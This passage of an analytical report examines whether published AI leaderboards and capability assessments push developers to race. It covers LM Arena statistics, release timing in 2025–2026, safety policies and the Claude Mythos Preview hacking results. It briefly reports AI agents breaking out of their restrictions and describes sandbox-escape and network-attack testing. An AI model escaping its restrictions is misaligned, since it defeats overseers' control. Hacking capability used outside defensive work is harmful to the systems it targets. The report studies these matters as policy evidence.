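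The time fell by about a third, but the checks hardly fell at all. This may be because scientists plan to work longer hours or do every check less thoroughly, or because they are reluctant to admit that they would skip one. About nine in ten of the people invited did not finish the survey, so those who did may not be typical. The database is better evidence that haste lowers quality, because it records what scientists did rather than what they said they would do.

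Later teams eventually replaced many poor structures with better ones, closing about three quarters of the gap in quality, but they usually had to start again. Hill and Stein put the cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. As in AI, much of the harm from haste fell on other people. But a poor protein structure wastes money and may delay a drug, and scientists can always redo it, whereas nobody could undo the release of an AI model that helped someone start an epidemic.

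None of this tests disclosure directly, since Hill and Stein varied whether scientists believed they had a rival, not whether they could see its progress. It suggests that false beliefs about rivals could do harm. In a separate question, biologists put the chance that another team was working on a similar project at 57% for a modest project and 72% for a promising one. The database implies that at most about a tenth of structures were part of a recorded race. The database misses teams that gave up, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many scientists hurry to beat rivals who don't exist. A public register of current projects might slow these scientists down. The leading AI developers already know who their rivals are, so a published score could change only their beliefs about how close those rivals are.

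## Observation: what AI developers do when rankings change

If published rankings make developers try harder, a developer that falls behind should then improve its models faster. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, looked for this pattern in the records of LM Arena, the voting leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. The records cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026.

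### Catching up on LM Arena

LM Arena rates models overall and in categories such as coding, maths and creative writing. The gap between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other. On the usual scale, a model with a 10-point lead should win about 51% of the votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

Raman and colleagues used eight categories and the 12 developers that had replaced their top-rated model at least four times, which gave them 106 replacements. In each category, they measured how far the old model trailed the best rival and how much higher the new model scored. They then estimated β in this equation:

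improvement = β × gap + developer's usual improvement in the category + everyone's usual improvement in the category that quarter + an unexplained remainder

The two middle terms stop the estimate from merely reflecting that some developers always improve quickly at coding, say, or that all of them did so in one particular quarter. The main estimate of β was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.117. A gap 10 points wider therefore went with 4.8 points more improvement in the next model. The estimate was positive for ten of the 12 developers, and it stayed positive in every variation that Raman and colleagues tried:

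| Comparison | Extra improvement after a gap 10 points wider |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 4.8 points |
| Gap to the second-best rival instead of the best | 4.9 points |
| Releases in 2025 only | 4.6 points |
| Releases in 2026 only | 8.5 points |
| Categories compared within the same release | 9.5 points |

Some catching up would appear even if no developer looked at a ranking. Suppose a model's true coding rating is 1,400, but unlucky votes give it 1,390, so its gap to the leader looks 10 points too wide. If its successor is just as good and gets an accurate rating, the successor seems to be a 10-point improvement. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

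Raman and colleagues corrected for such errors using LM Arena's own estimates of each rating's uncertainty, which lowered β only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 contests between models randomly into two halves and rated the models separately on each. Any "improvement" from one half to the other had to be chance, because the models were the same. Chance produced about 1 point of improvement for every 10 points of gap, far less than the 4.8 points corresponding to a β of 0.480. The contests came from only four months of 2025 and three of the eight categories, so they give only a rough idea of the problem's size.

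Luck also affects the models themselves. A new model may turn out worse at maths than its developer intended, and the next one will probably be closer to the developer's usual standard whatever rivals do. Correcting for voting errors doesn't remove this effect, and the method may exaggerate it because it compares each release with an average based on only about nine releases per developer. That problem gets worse when the data cover a single year, so the higher figure for 2026 is weak evidence that the race has intensified.

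A gap can widen because a developer's own model is weak or because a rival's is strong, and Raman and colleagues estimated the two effects separately. A developer's own weakness mattered, because when its model was rated unusually low, only about 36% of the shortfall carried over to its next model. They detected no effect from a rival's strength; when the best rival was 10 points stronger, the developer's next model scored 0.8 points lower, with a margin of error from about 3 points lower to 1.5 points higher.

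This is the study's most useful result on the question of publication. Developers can find many of their own weaknesses by testing in private, but a public leaderboard also shows them how strong their rivals are. That extra information seems to have made little difference. Developers may still respond to their rivals, but the response would be hard to detect because matching a breakthrough may take more than one release and most developers face the same leading rival at any given time.

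Raman and colleagues say they have not shown that evaluation causes any of these patterns. In their own theoretical model, the patterns could instead arise because a developer with a weak spot still has easy improvements left to make. LM Arena was also open throughout the period, so there is no comparison with a time when developers couldn't see the rankings.

The field has also become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, and its margin over the 50th fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Narrow gaps are worrying because, in the 2013 model, they lead developers to take fewer precautions. But the leaderboard may not be what narrowed them, since developers also copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, and voters may find it harder to tell very good models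 apart. The ratings measure only performance, so they can't show whether any developer took fewer precautions to achieve it.

### OpenAI's code red

The best-known reaction to a rival's model came after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, with strong results in maths, coding and reasoning about images. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Goldman (2025) describes the memo in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, drawing on a report by The Information. Altman wrote that "we are at a critical time for ChatGPT" and moved resources into improving it, postponing OpenAI's advertising plans to make room. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he also asked staff to delay work on autonomous AI agents.

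The memo promised a new reasoning model that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reported that GPT-5.2 tied with Gemini 3 Pro at 62 points on Artificial Analysis' coding index.

OpenAI almost certainly didn't build GPT-5.2 in ten days in response to losing its lead. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), executives said that OpenAI had worked on the model for "many months" and that it was wrong to see it as a response to Gemini 3. They also said that some customers had been testing it for several weeks, from which Fortune (2025) inferred that OpenAI had finished it before the memo. OpenAI had an interest in making these claims, but nobody could have trained and tested such a model in ten days.

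Particle.news' *OpenAI Reportedly Fast-Tracks GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT After ‘Code Red’*, citing The Verge, said that OpenAI had brought the launch forward to about 9 December. If so, the code red may have sped up the release, but only by days or weeks.

Benchmark scores were also only one of OpenAI's problems. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) attributes the memo to slowing ChatGPT traffic and fear of losing customers to Google, though it also notes that Google led most of LM Arena's rankings. Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October, compared with 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. OpenAI reportedly wanted faster replies, steadier performance and more personalisation, which are improvements a company makes when it is worried about losing users. OpenAI would have seen its traffic slow even if nobody had published a score for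 Gemini 3.

Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, after the launch of ChatGPT, because the popular product threatened Google's search business. A code red may also be less of an emergency than the name suggests. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, describes it as a way to make staff concentrate on one goal.

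None of these accounts gives evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety tests of GPT-5.2. An earlier launch leaves less time for late checks, but nobody has identified a check that OpenAI dropped. OpenAI also delayed work on autonomous agents, which are among the riskier things it builds. In April 2025, seven months before Gemini 3, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, and dated the change from the release of GPT-4. Competition may well explain those shorter reviews, but the code red came too late to have caused them.

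### Close races and voluntary pauses in 2026

Releases came even closer together in autumn 2026. 字母榜's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's slowing growth, reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 only 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, at 40% of the price of Claude Fable 5.1. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price, and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6.2. As with GPT-5.2, the intervals are too short for one company to have built its model in response to another's. A rival's launch could still have affected the release date and the price. A price cut can make a model more dangerous only by giving more people access to it.

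Spending on research rose too. 字母榜 reported, citing OpenAI's own figures, that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. The increase may be a sign of racing, but researchers would also use agents more if the agents had become more useful.

Some developers slowed down in the same months. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Time cover story, says that OpenAI paused training stronger models after AI agents broke out of their restrictions. OpenAI paused training again in September to do safety research. On 30 November, Anthropic had the top model on Artificial Analysis' index. That day, it said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

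If close rankings always made developers rush, these pauses would not have happened. The companies seem to have given more weight to what they had learned about the dangers of their own models than to their rank. Anthropic's pause also resembles that of a leader in the 2013 model that knows it is far enough ahead to be careful, although Anthropic's lead was not large. But a company that holds back a release can still develop the model and use it internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In early December it was still too soon to tell whether rivals would use the pause to catch up or follow Anthropic's example.

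### Working on the score

A developer can also rise in a ranking without building a better model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised testing many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best result. It counted 27 versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators replied that every developer could submit as many versions as it liked. That answers the charge of favouritism, but a score chosen this way can still mislead.

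Suppose the 27 versions are equally good, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will then be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release will gradually correct this, but by then the company will have had press coverage for the inflated rating. If the versions differ in quality, the developer picks the one that voters like best, and that version keeps its advantage as new votes come in. But voters may like it for its tone or formatting, which would not make it better at research or hacking.

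A ranking can also change by chance. Sadeghi and colleagues cite work showing that removing a tiny fraction of the votes can put a different model in first place. A company that sped up development after losing first place this way would be reacting to a change that didn't reflect a rival's progress.

It is harder to say whether high scores on difficult tests reflect general progress. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so which of the two models looks better depends on the setup used.

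Such a large rise in eight months, by more than one company, is unlikely to come only from gaming the test. But it didn't carry over to every other test. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better on Artificial Analysis' test of coding agents than GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier, according to 字母榜, even though its overall index score rose. The gap of almost 30 points between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups also shows how much a developer can gain by fitting the setup to the model. Some of that work may help with other tasks, but nobody has published a breakdown showing how much.

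Good scores did not bring GPT-6.2 Astra many customers either. In the week to 3 December, it accounted for 5.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. GPT-6 Astra had reached 23.9% at the same point after its release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, connects the weak launch with OpenAI's stalled growth. 爱范儿 makes a similar point about earlier models, which led leaderboards but were not good enough as products. If executives conclude that customers care little about the top score, they will have less reason to chase it.

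Developers still have a reason to stay near the top of the rankings. Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 points of LM Arena's leader handled 70% of the text that passed through OpenRouter. People may choose these models for their quality rather than their ranking, but a developer that fell far behind would probably lose business either way.

On this evidence, privately testing many versions mostly diverts staff and computing power without making AI much more capable. Hard tests, however, probably speed up progress on the abilities they measure. In Raman and colleagues' theoretical model, developers invest more in a category when the ranking gives it more weight. An evaluator worried about racing might therefore do more good by choosing carefully what to rank than by not publishing. For example, a public ranking of hacking ability gives developers a worse target than a ranking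 of how well models resist misuse.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

A published assessment could weaken precautions most directly through developers' own safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promises first to confirm rigorously that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Critics objected to the clause at once (Fortune, 2025). On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, though OpenAI may have reworded the clause since 2025.

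A capability score alone could not meet the conditions of this clause. It might show that a rival's system was dangerous, but not that its safeguards were poor. AISI, for instance, switches safeguards off for its hacking tests. The rival must also have released the system, so a report on an internal model would not be enough. OpenAI can't inspect a rival's safeguards directly, so it would have to rely partly on published tests and its own attempts to bypass those safeguards. A good public report on them could therefore prevent OpenAI from relaxing its rules by mistake.

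Anthropic has already loosened a commitment because of its rivals. In February 2026, it gave up its policy of reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time, as quoted by PC Gamer, that "unilateral commitments" made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep promises that a company won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

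Anthropic's policy revision is the clearest evidence that rivals' progress can affect a developer's safety commitments. It doesn't show that published assessments were responsible, because Anthropic could learn about its rivals' products and plans in other ways. The company was also preparing for a future problem. The revised policy describes a world in which one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, and adds that this "has not yet arisen".

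Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed while it has a significant lead |
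| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case of this kind | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

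These promises take effect when Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals, so it has more freedom without that evidence. If developers kept their safeguards secret, the second and third rows of the table would be empty. In this respect, publishing assessments of rivals' precautions would make Anthropic more careful. Amodei claims that good practices already spread in a similar way. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in it. Amodei gives no figures and has an obvious interest in telling this story, but it fits the experiment in which players tended to copy a rival's caution or carelessness.

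Anthropic's promise to delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". An assessment showing that a competitor had caught up could end that promise.

Anthropic's policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or one that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. By 10 November, Anthropic had changed the wording in its stock-market filing from "may imminently meet" this threshold to "has met" it, according to Techkoll's Swedish news summary, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

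Whether Anthropic must now delay depends on how close its rivals are to the same threshold, which leaderboards of finished models don't show. An outside assessment of research at OpenAI or Google, like the one METR made at Anthropic, would be much more informative. Anthropic's promise to delay requires clear evidence of a lead, which the assessment would provide if it found that AI was barely speeding up its rivals' work. The promise would not apply if their acceleration was similar to Anthropic's.

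## A case from 2026: results published without the model

Developers usually publish a model's test results on the day they start selling it, so it is hard to tell whether rivals are reacting to the results or to the product. Claude Mythos Preview is a partial exception. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for the model but did not put it on general sale, mainly because it was so good at hacking. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model that ordinary customers couldn't buy, and its safety policy did not require it to hold the model back.

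For nine weeks, until Anthropic released a closely related model on 9 June, most competitors could read the results but not test the model. If rivals changed course in those weeks, they were probably not reacting to lost sales, because the model was hardly on sale.

This case does not completely separate publishing results from releasing the model, because Anthropic gave some organisations access for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners and mentions more than 40 other organisations, and some partners had been using the model for several weeks. Google, a direct competitor of Anthropic, was one of the eleven. OpenAI was not a named partner and Chinese companies had no access, so their reactions are more informative than Google's about the effect of publishing the results.

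| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI opens a restricted programme for security work |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos |
| March | A data leak reveals that Mythos exists |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the system card |
| 14 April | OpenAI announces GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 7 May | OpenAI starts to offer GPT-5.5-Cyber |
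| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |

### What rivals could learn from the card

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 67%. The card also reported that, in outside tests, Mythos could not complete an attack on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted software).

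Rivals could also see from the card how far behind they were. Mythos led in 17 of the card's 18 comparisons with competitors' published scores, according to R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026). Its median lead in those 17 was 13.1 points.

Anthropic also estimated that its models' general capability had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when the faster trend is taken to have started. It attributed the speedup to advances by human researchers but withheld the details as "research-sensitive". Rivals therefore learned that such advances were possible, but not what they were.

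*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), soon provided an independent check. The model passed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. (AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.5 put the figure at 68.6%.) Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one.

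### How large the advance was

Epoch AI published the best outside estimate two months later, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 hacking tests into one index and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Most of these tests measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw.

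The advance in finding new flaws is less certain. In April, the number of serious flaws on record across 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above that level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched.

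In spring, outsiders disagreed about whether Mythos was ahead of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that some testers had used an early version of Mythos, and that both models scored close to the maximum on several tests. So even after Anthropic published a detailed card, rivals knew only roughly how far apart they were, unlike the teams in the public case of the 2013 model.

The cause of the advance is also disputed. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Mythos fits the earlier trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed, though he considers the renewed ability to build larger models a break in itself. If size explains much of the gain, the March leak may have given competitors the most useful hint, since the leaked documents described a new class of model "larger than Opus". A rival can act on that hint by spending more on computing power.

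### OpenAI's response

OpenAI made its first move a week after the card, offering GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted defenders. The model is a version of the existing GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. Heise's *After Anthropic Mythos* presented it as OpenAI's answer to Anthropic.

OpenAI had begun moving toward restricted access earlier. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which OpenAI dated 5 February, invited security teams to apply for access to "even more cyber capable or permissive models". Two days after Anthropic published the card, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already "finalizing" a restricted security product. Axios first reported that OpenAI would limit the release of its next main model, as Anthropic had done, but later corrected the story.

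OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) doesn't mention Mythos, and presents GPT-5.4-Cyber as preparation for OpenAI's own coming models. This is weak evidence that OpenAI wasn't responding to Mythos, since a company is unlikely to say that it is copying a rival. But the February programme rules out the possibility that OpenAI decided to build a restricted hacking model only after reading the card. At most, the card made OpenAI announce the model sooner or open the programme to more people.

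GPT-5.5 was also well under way. Altman told staff in late March that OpenAI had finished the main stage of training and expected to have the model, then called Spud, in "a few weeks", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. OpenAI was closing its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for the model. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's publication and about when Altman had expected.

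OpenAI was also under pressure before the system card came out. In *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*, a column Bloomberg published early on 7 April, Olson (2026) described a company that was losing consumers to Google and business customers to Anthropic, and for which everything depended on Spud. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, points out that GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4 and connects that pace with the fight for business customers. This is good evidence of a race, but the race had already begun when the system card was published.

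OpenAI also had little to learn from Anthropic about what was possible, since it had already trained a model with roughly similar hacking scores. Knowing that a capability is possible matters more to developers that are further behind.

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's example of holding back its best model. On 14 April it wrote that it expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for its more powerful upcoming models, and it then released GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers. OpenAI might have accepted more risk than Anthropic did, though Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was weaker than Anthropic's model at exploiting flaws. OpenAI might also have made the same choice if Anthropic had published nothing. Neither announcement indicates that OpenAI cut any of its safety tests.

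The clearest reaction came from OpenAI, which sent some investors a note in the week of the publication arguing that it had more computing power than Anthropic. Ghaffary's *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* reports that OpenAI put its own capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4, and said that its lead was growing. OpenAI also cited an analyst's suggestion that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers. According to The Decoder, the note was probably a response to Mythos.

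In the note, OpenAI defended spending plans it already had, and Ghaffary reports no increase in them. In the same week, OpenAI paused a data centre project in the UK because of energy costs. So the results may have led OpenAI to boast about its spending, but they did not visibly lead it to spend more.

An OpenAI memo to staff in April was more hostile. The memo accused Anthropic of building its story on "fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new Spud model will make all its products*. This is slight evidence that the episode increased hostility between the two companies. However, they were already on bad terms, and the complaint was about Anthropic's restrictions rather than its scores.

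### Chinese developers: knowing the score without having the model

Chinese companies could learn less from Mythos than from most American models. Developers often improve a model by distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's outputs. They can also study how the stronger model approaches problems. They can do neither if all they have is a score. The technology outlet Founder Park argues that if American companies stop selling their best models, laggards will be unable to distil them and will find it increasingly hard even to discover how they work. Its article appears in *Claude Mythos*, ChinaTalk's collection of translated Chinese reactions.

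Anthropic's later behaviour supports this view. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it blocked requests connected with distillation and made the model worse at helping people build advanced AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, it didn't tell users when this was happening at first, but changed the rule after developers protested. Anthropic had published its scores freely but tried to limit what competitors could get from the model.

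Most of the commentators accepted the results as genuine. One influencer wrote that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but was telling them exactly how strong it was. Founder Park compared the arrangement to selling protection, with Anthropic announcing a threat and then charging approved companies for a defence. The technology outlet GeekPark was more sympathetic, arguing that disclosing the danger would prompt people to defend themselves, while releasing the model could cause a catastrophe.

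China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried about security more than prestige. Foreign companies in Project Glasswing could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in software that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies also use. Chinese companies would have to find the flaws themselves, which would cost more and leave them exposed for longer. Exclusion from Project Glasswing therefore gives China as much reason to build its own version of Mythos as the test results do. If Anthropic had given the model to the same partners and published nothing, China would have had the same disadvantage without knowing it.

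These are all opinions, and none of the commentators in ChinaTalk's collection reports that a Chinese developer raised its budget or brought forward a release because of Mythos. The nearest thing to a change of policy came in the summer, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, citing Reuters, reported that Chinese authorities had met technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's best models. By then, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and the US government had restricted it, so China may have been copying American policy or protecting its own technology. Axios also quotes a prediction by Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, that China would have a model as good as Fable before the first quarter of 2027. Tang's target was the model on sale, and a forecast is not evidence that anybody had sped up.

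### How governments reacted

Within about a week, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, warned Wall Street executives to take Mythos seriously. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Treasury's technology staff were also trying to get access to look for flaws in their own systems. The findings about hacking are the obvious cause of both. But Anthropic had been discussing the model with American officials before it published anything, so the government could have warned the banks using private information. Publication mattered more to institutions that Anthropic had not briefed.

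AISI's tests had a different cause, because they required access to Mythos and not just published information about it. Publishing the results gave an audience to the accompanying advice to install updates promptly, control access and keep good logs.

In June, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. The June release probably triggered the restrictions, since the government had not imposed such controls on Mythos Preview during the nine weeks when only the results were widely available. But officials told Axios that Mythos had been a wake-up call, so the April findings may have made the government more willing to act.

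Scores alone did not determine whom the government restricted. During the restrictions, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, and announced more partnerships abroad. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* mentions reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed to the order. However, Epoch AI suspects that the best models have nearly reached the highest possible score on CyberGym. If so, models with similar scores might differ a good deal in real attacks.

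Access to Mythos was also a major subject at the G7 summit in June. Other governments presumably wanted the model because they had read or heard what it could do, so the published results contributed to the demand. But the leaders were negotiating over who could use it, a question the American restrictions had just made urgent.

These government reactions may have slowed a competitor. Axios reports that OpenAI delayed its next model, Sol, after consulting the US government, and it puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the delay. American officials were also considering a new body to vet AI models. The formal models of the race do not include governments, so they leave out the possibility that one developer's results alarm officials, who then hold back the others. The link to the April card is weak in this case, because officials were dealing with the June models by then.

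### Other explanations

The March leak makes the starting date uncertain. Nolan (2026) recalls in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Fortune revealed the model's existence before Anthropic announced it. A rival that changed its plans in late March would have done so without seeing any scores from the card, and comparing its behaviour before and after 7 April would miss the change.

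Information about the model also had more ways to spread than usual. About 50 organisations had the model in April, and Anthropic announced on 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that it would add about 150 more. Their staff could describe the model to colleagues, customers and acquaintances at other AI companies. Someone who had watched Mythos work for a month would know things about it that a competitor couldn't learn from a table of scores.

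Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the arrangement. It planned to charge partners $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million the model produced, once their free use ran out. In early June it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asks whether "most dangerous" had become another way of saying "most powerful". If customers and investors hear it that way, an evaluation of dangerous capabilities can advertise the model.

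Withholding the model removed the effect of current sales, but not of expected sales. Anthropic said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely. OpenAI could expect to compete with one within months, and may have been preparing for that product when it wrote to its investors.

This case also can't show how much of the reaction depended on the test results, because Anthropic made other announcements the same day. It claimed that AI could now surpass nearly all human hackers, launched a programme with some of the world's largest companies and refused to sell the model to anyone else. If it had done all this without publishing any scores, the banks would probably still have received their warning and OpenAI might still have written its note. The detailed scores did make Anthropic's claims more credible, especially once AISI had reported its own.

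Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 in June also had several possible causes. Anthropic told Fortune that it had become more confident in its safeguards, which passed risky requests to a weaker model. But GPT-5.5 had been on sale for almost seven weeks, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Competition may have shortened the period of restraint, though GPT-5.5 would have competed with Anthropic's products even if nobody had published its scores.

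Nine weeks is also too short to reveal the response that would matter most, a developer moving money or researchers into hacking abilities. If a developer did this after reading the card in April, its models might not show the results until the autumn. OpenAI's Astra models did show such abilities then, but this is weak evidence that the card influenced OpenAI. Fable 5 had been on sale for months by that time, and OpenAI had its own reasons to improve at coding, which also makes a model better at hacking. Comparing the budgets and schedules that OpenAI and the Chinese developers had in early March with those they had in May would give much better evidence, but companies rarely let outsiders see such plans.

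## What governments and the public do with published assessments

Rival developers read capability assessments, but so do lawmakers, network defenders and companies choosing software, who would lose something if evaluators published less. How much they would lose depends on how they use the results and whether someone could share them privately instead.

### What developers have to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of the most advanced AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. When these developers release a model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can publish all of this in a system card. The law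 defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a real chance that the model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

California's disclosure law, SB 53, does not require developers to publish benchmark scores or compare their models with other companies' models. A developer could comply by summarising its tests for weapons and hacking risks, without ever publishing how well its model writes code. Developers supply most of the material for rankings by choice, so a government could discourage rankings and still keep its disclosure law. California's lawmakers don't seem to have been worried about a race, since they listed competition among the things that greater transparency could advance.

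Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment of models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The public can't get these documents through a records request, though from 2027 the office will publish anonymised incident information each year. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they describe and justify the redactions.

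The duties in New York's RAISE Act begin on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the act requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California. Developers must report incidents sooner in New York than in California, within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

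The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on confidential reporting than California's rules do. The July 2025 code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. They publish summaries only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks, so the public may get no summary at all. In California, a summary is public unless the developer can justify a cut.

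Developers write most of these disclosures themselves. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, complains that developers' risk reports consistently underestimate threats, and notes that no California law requires a developer to undergo an audit. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory independent verification. The state announced its next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Verification would make published results more useful to the public but also more convincing to rivals, who could be calmed or alarmed depending on what the results show.

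### What lawmakers need

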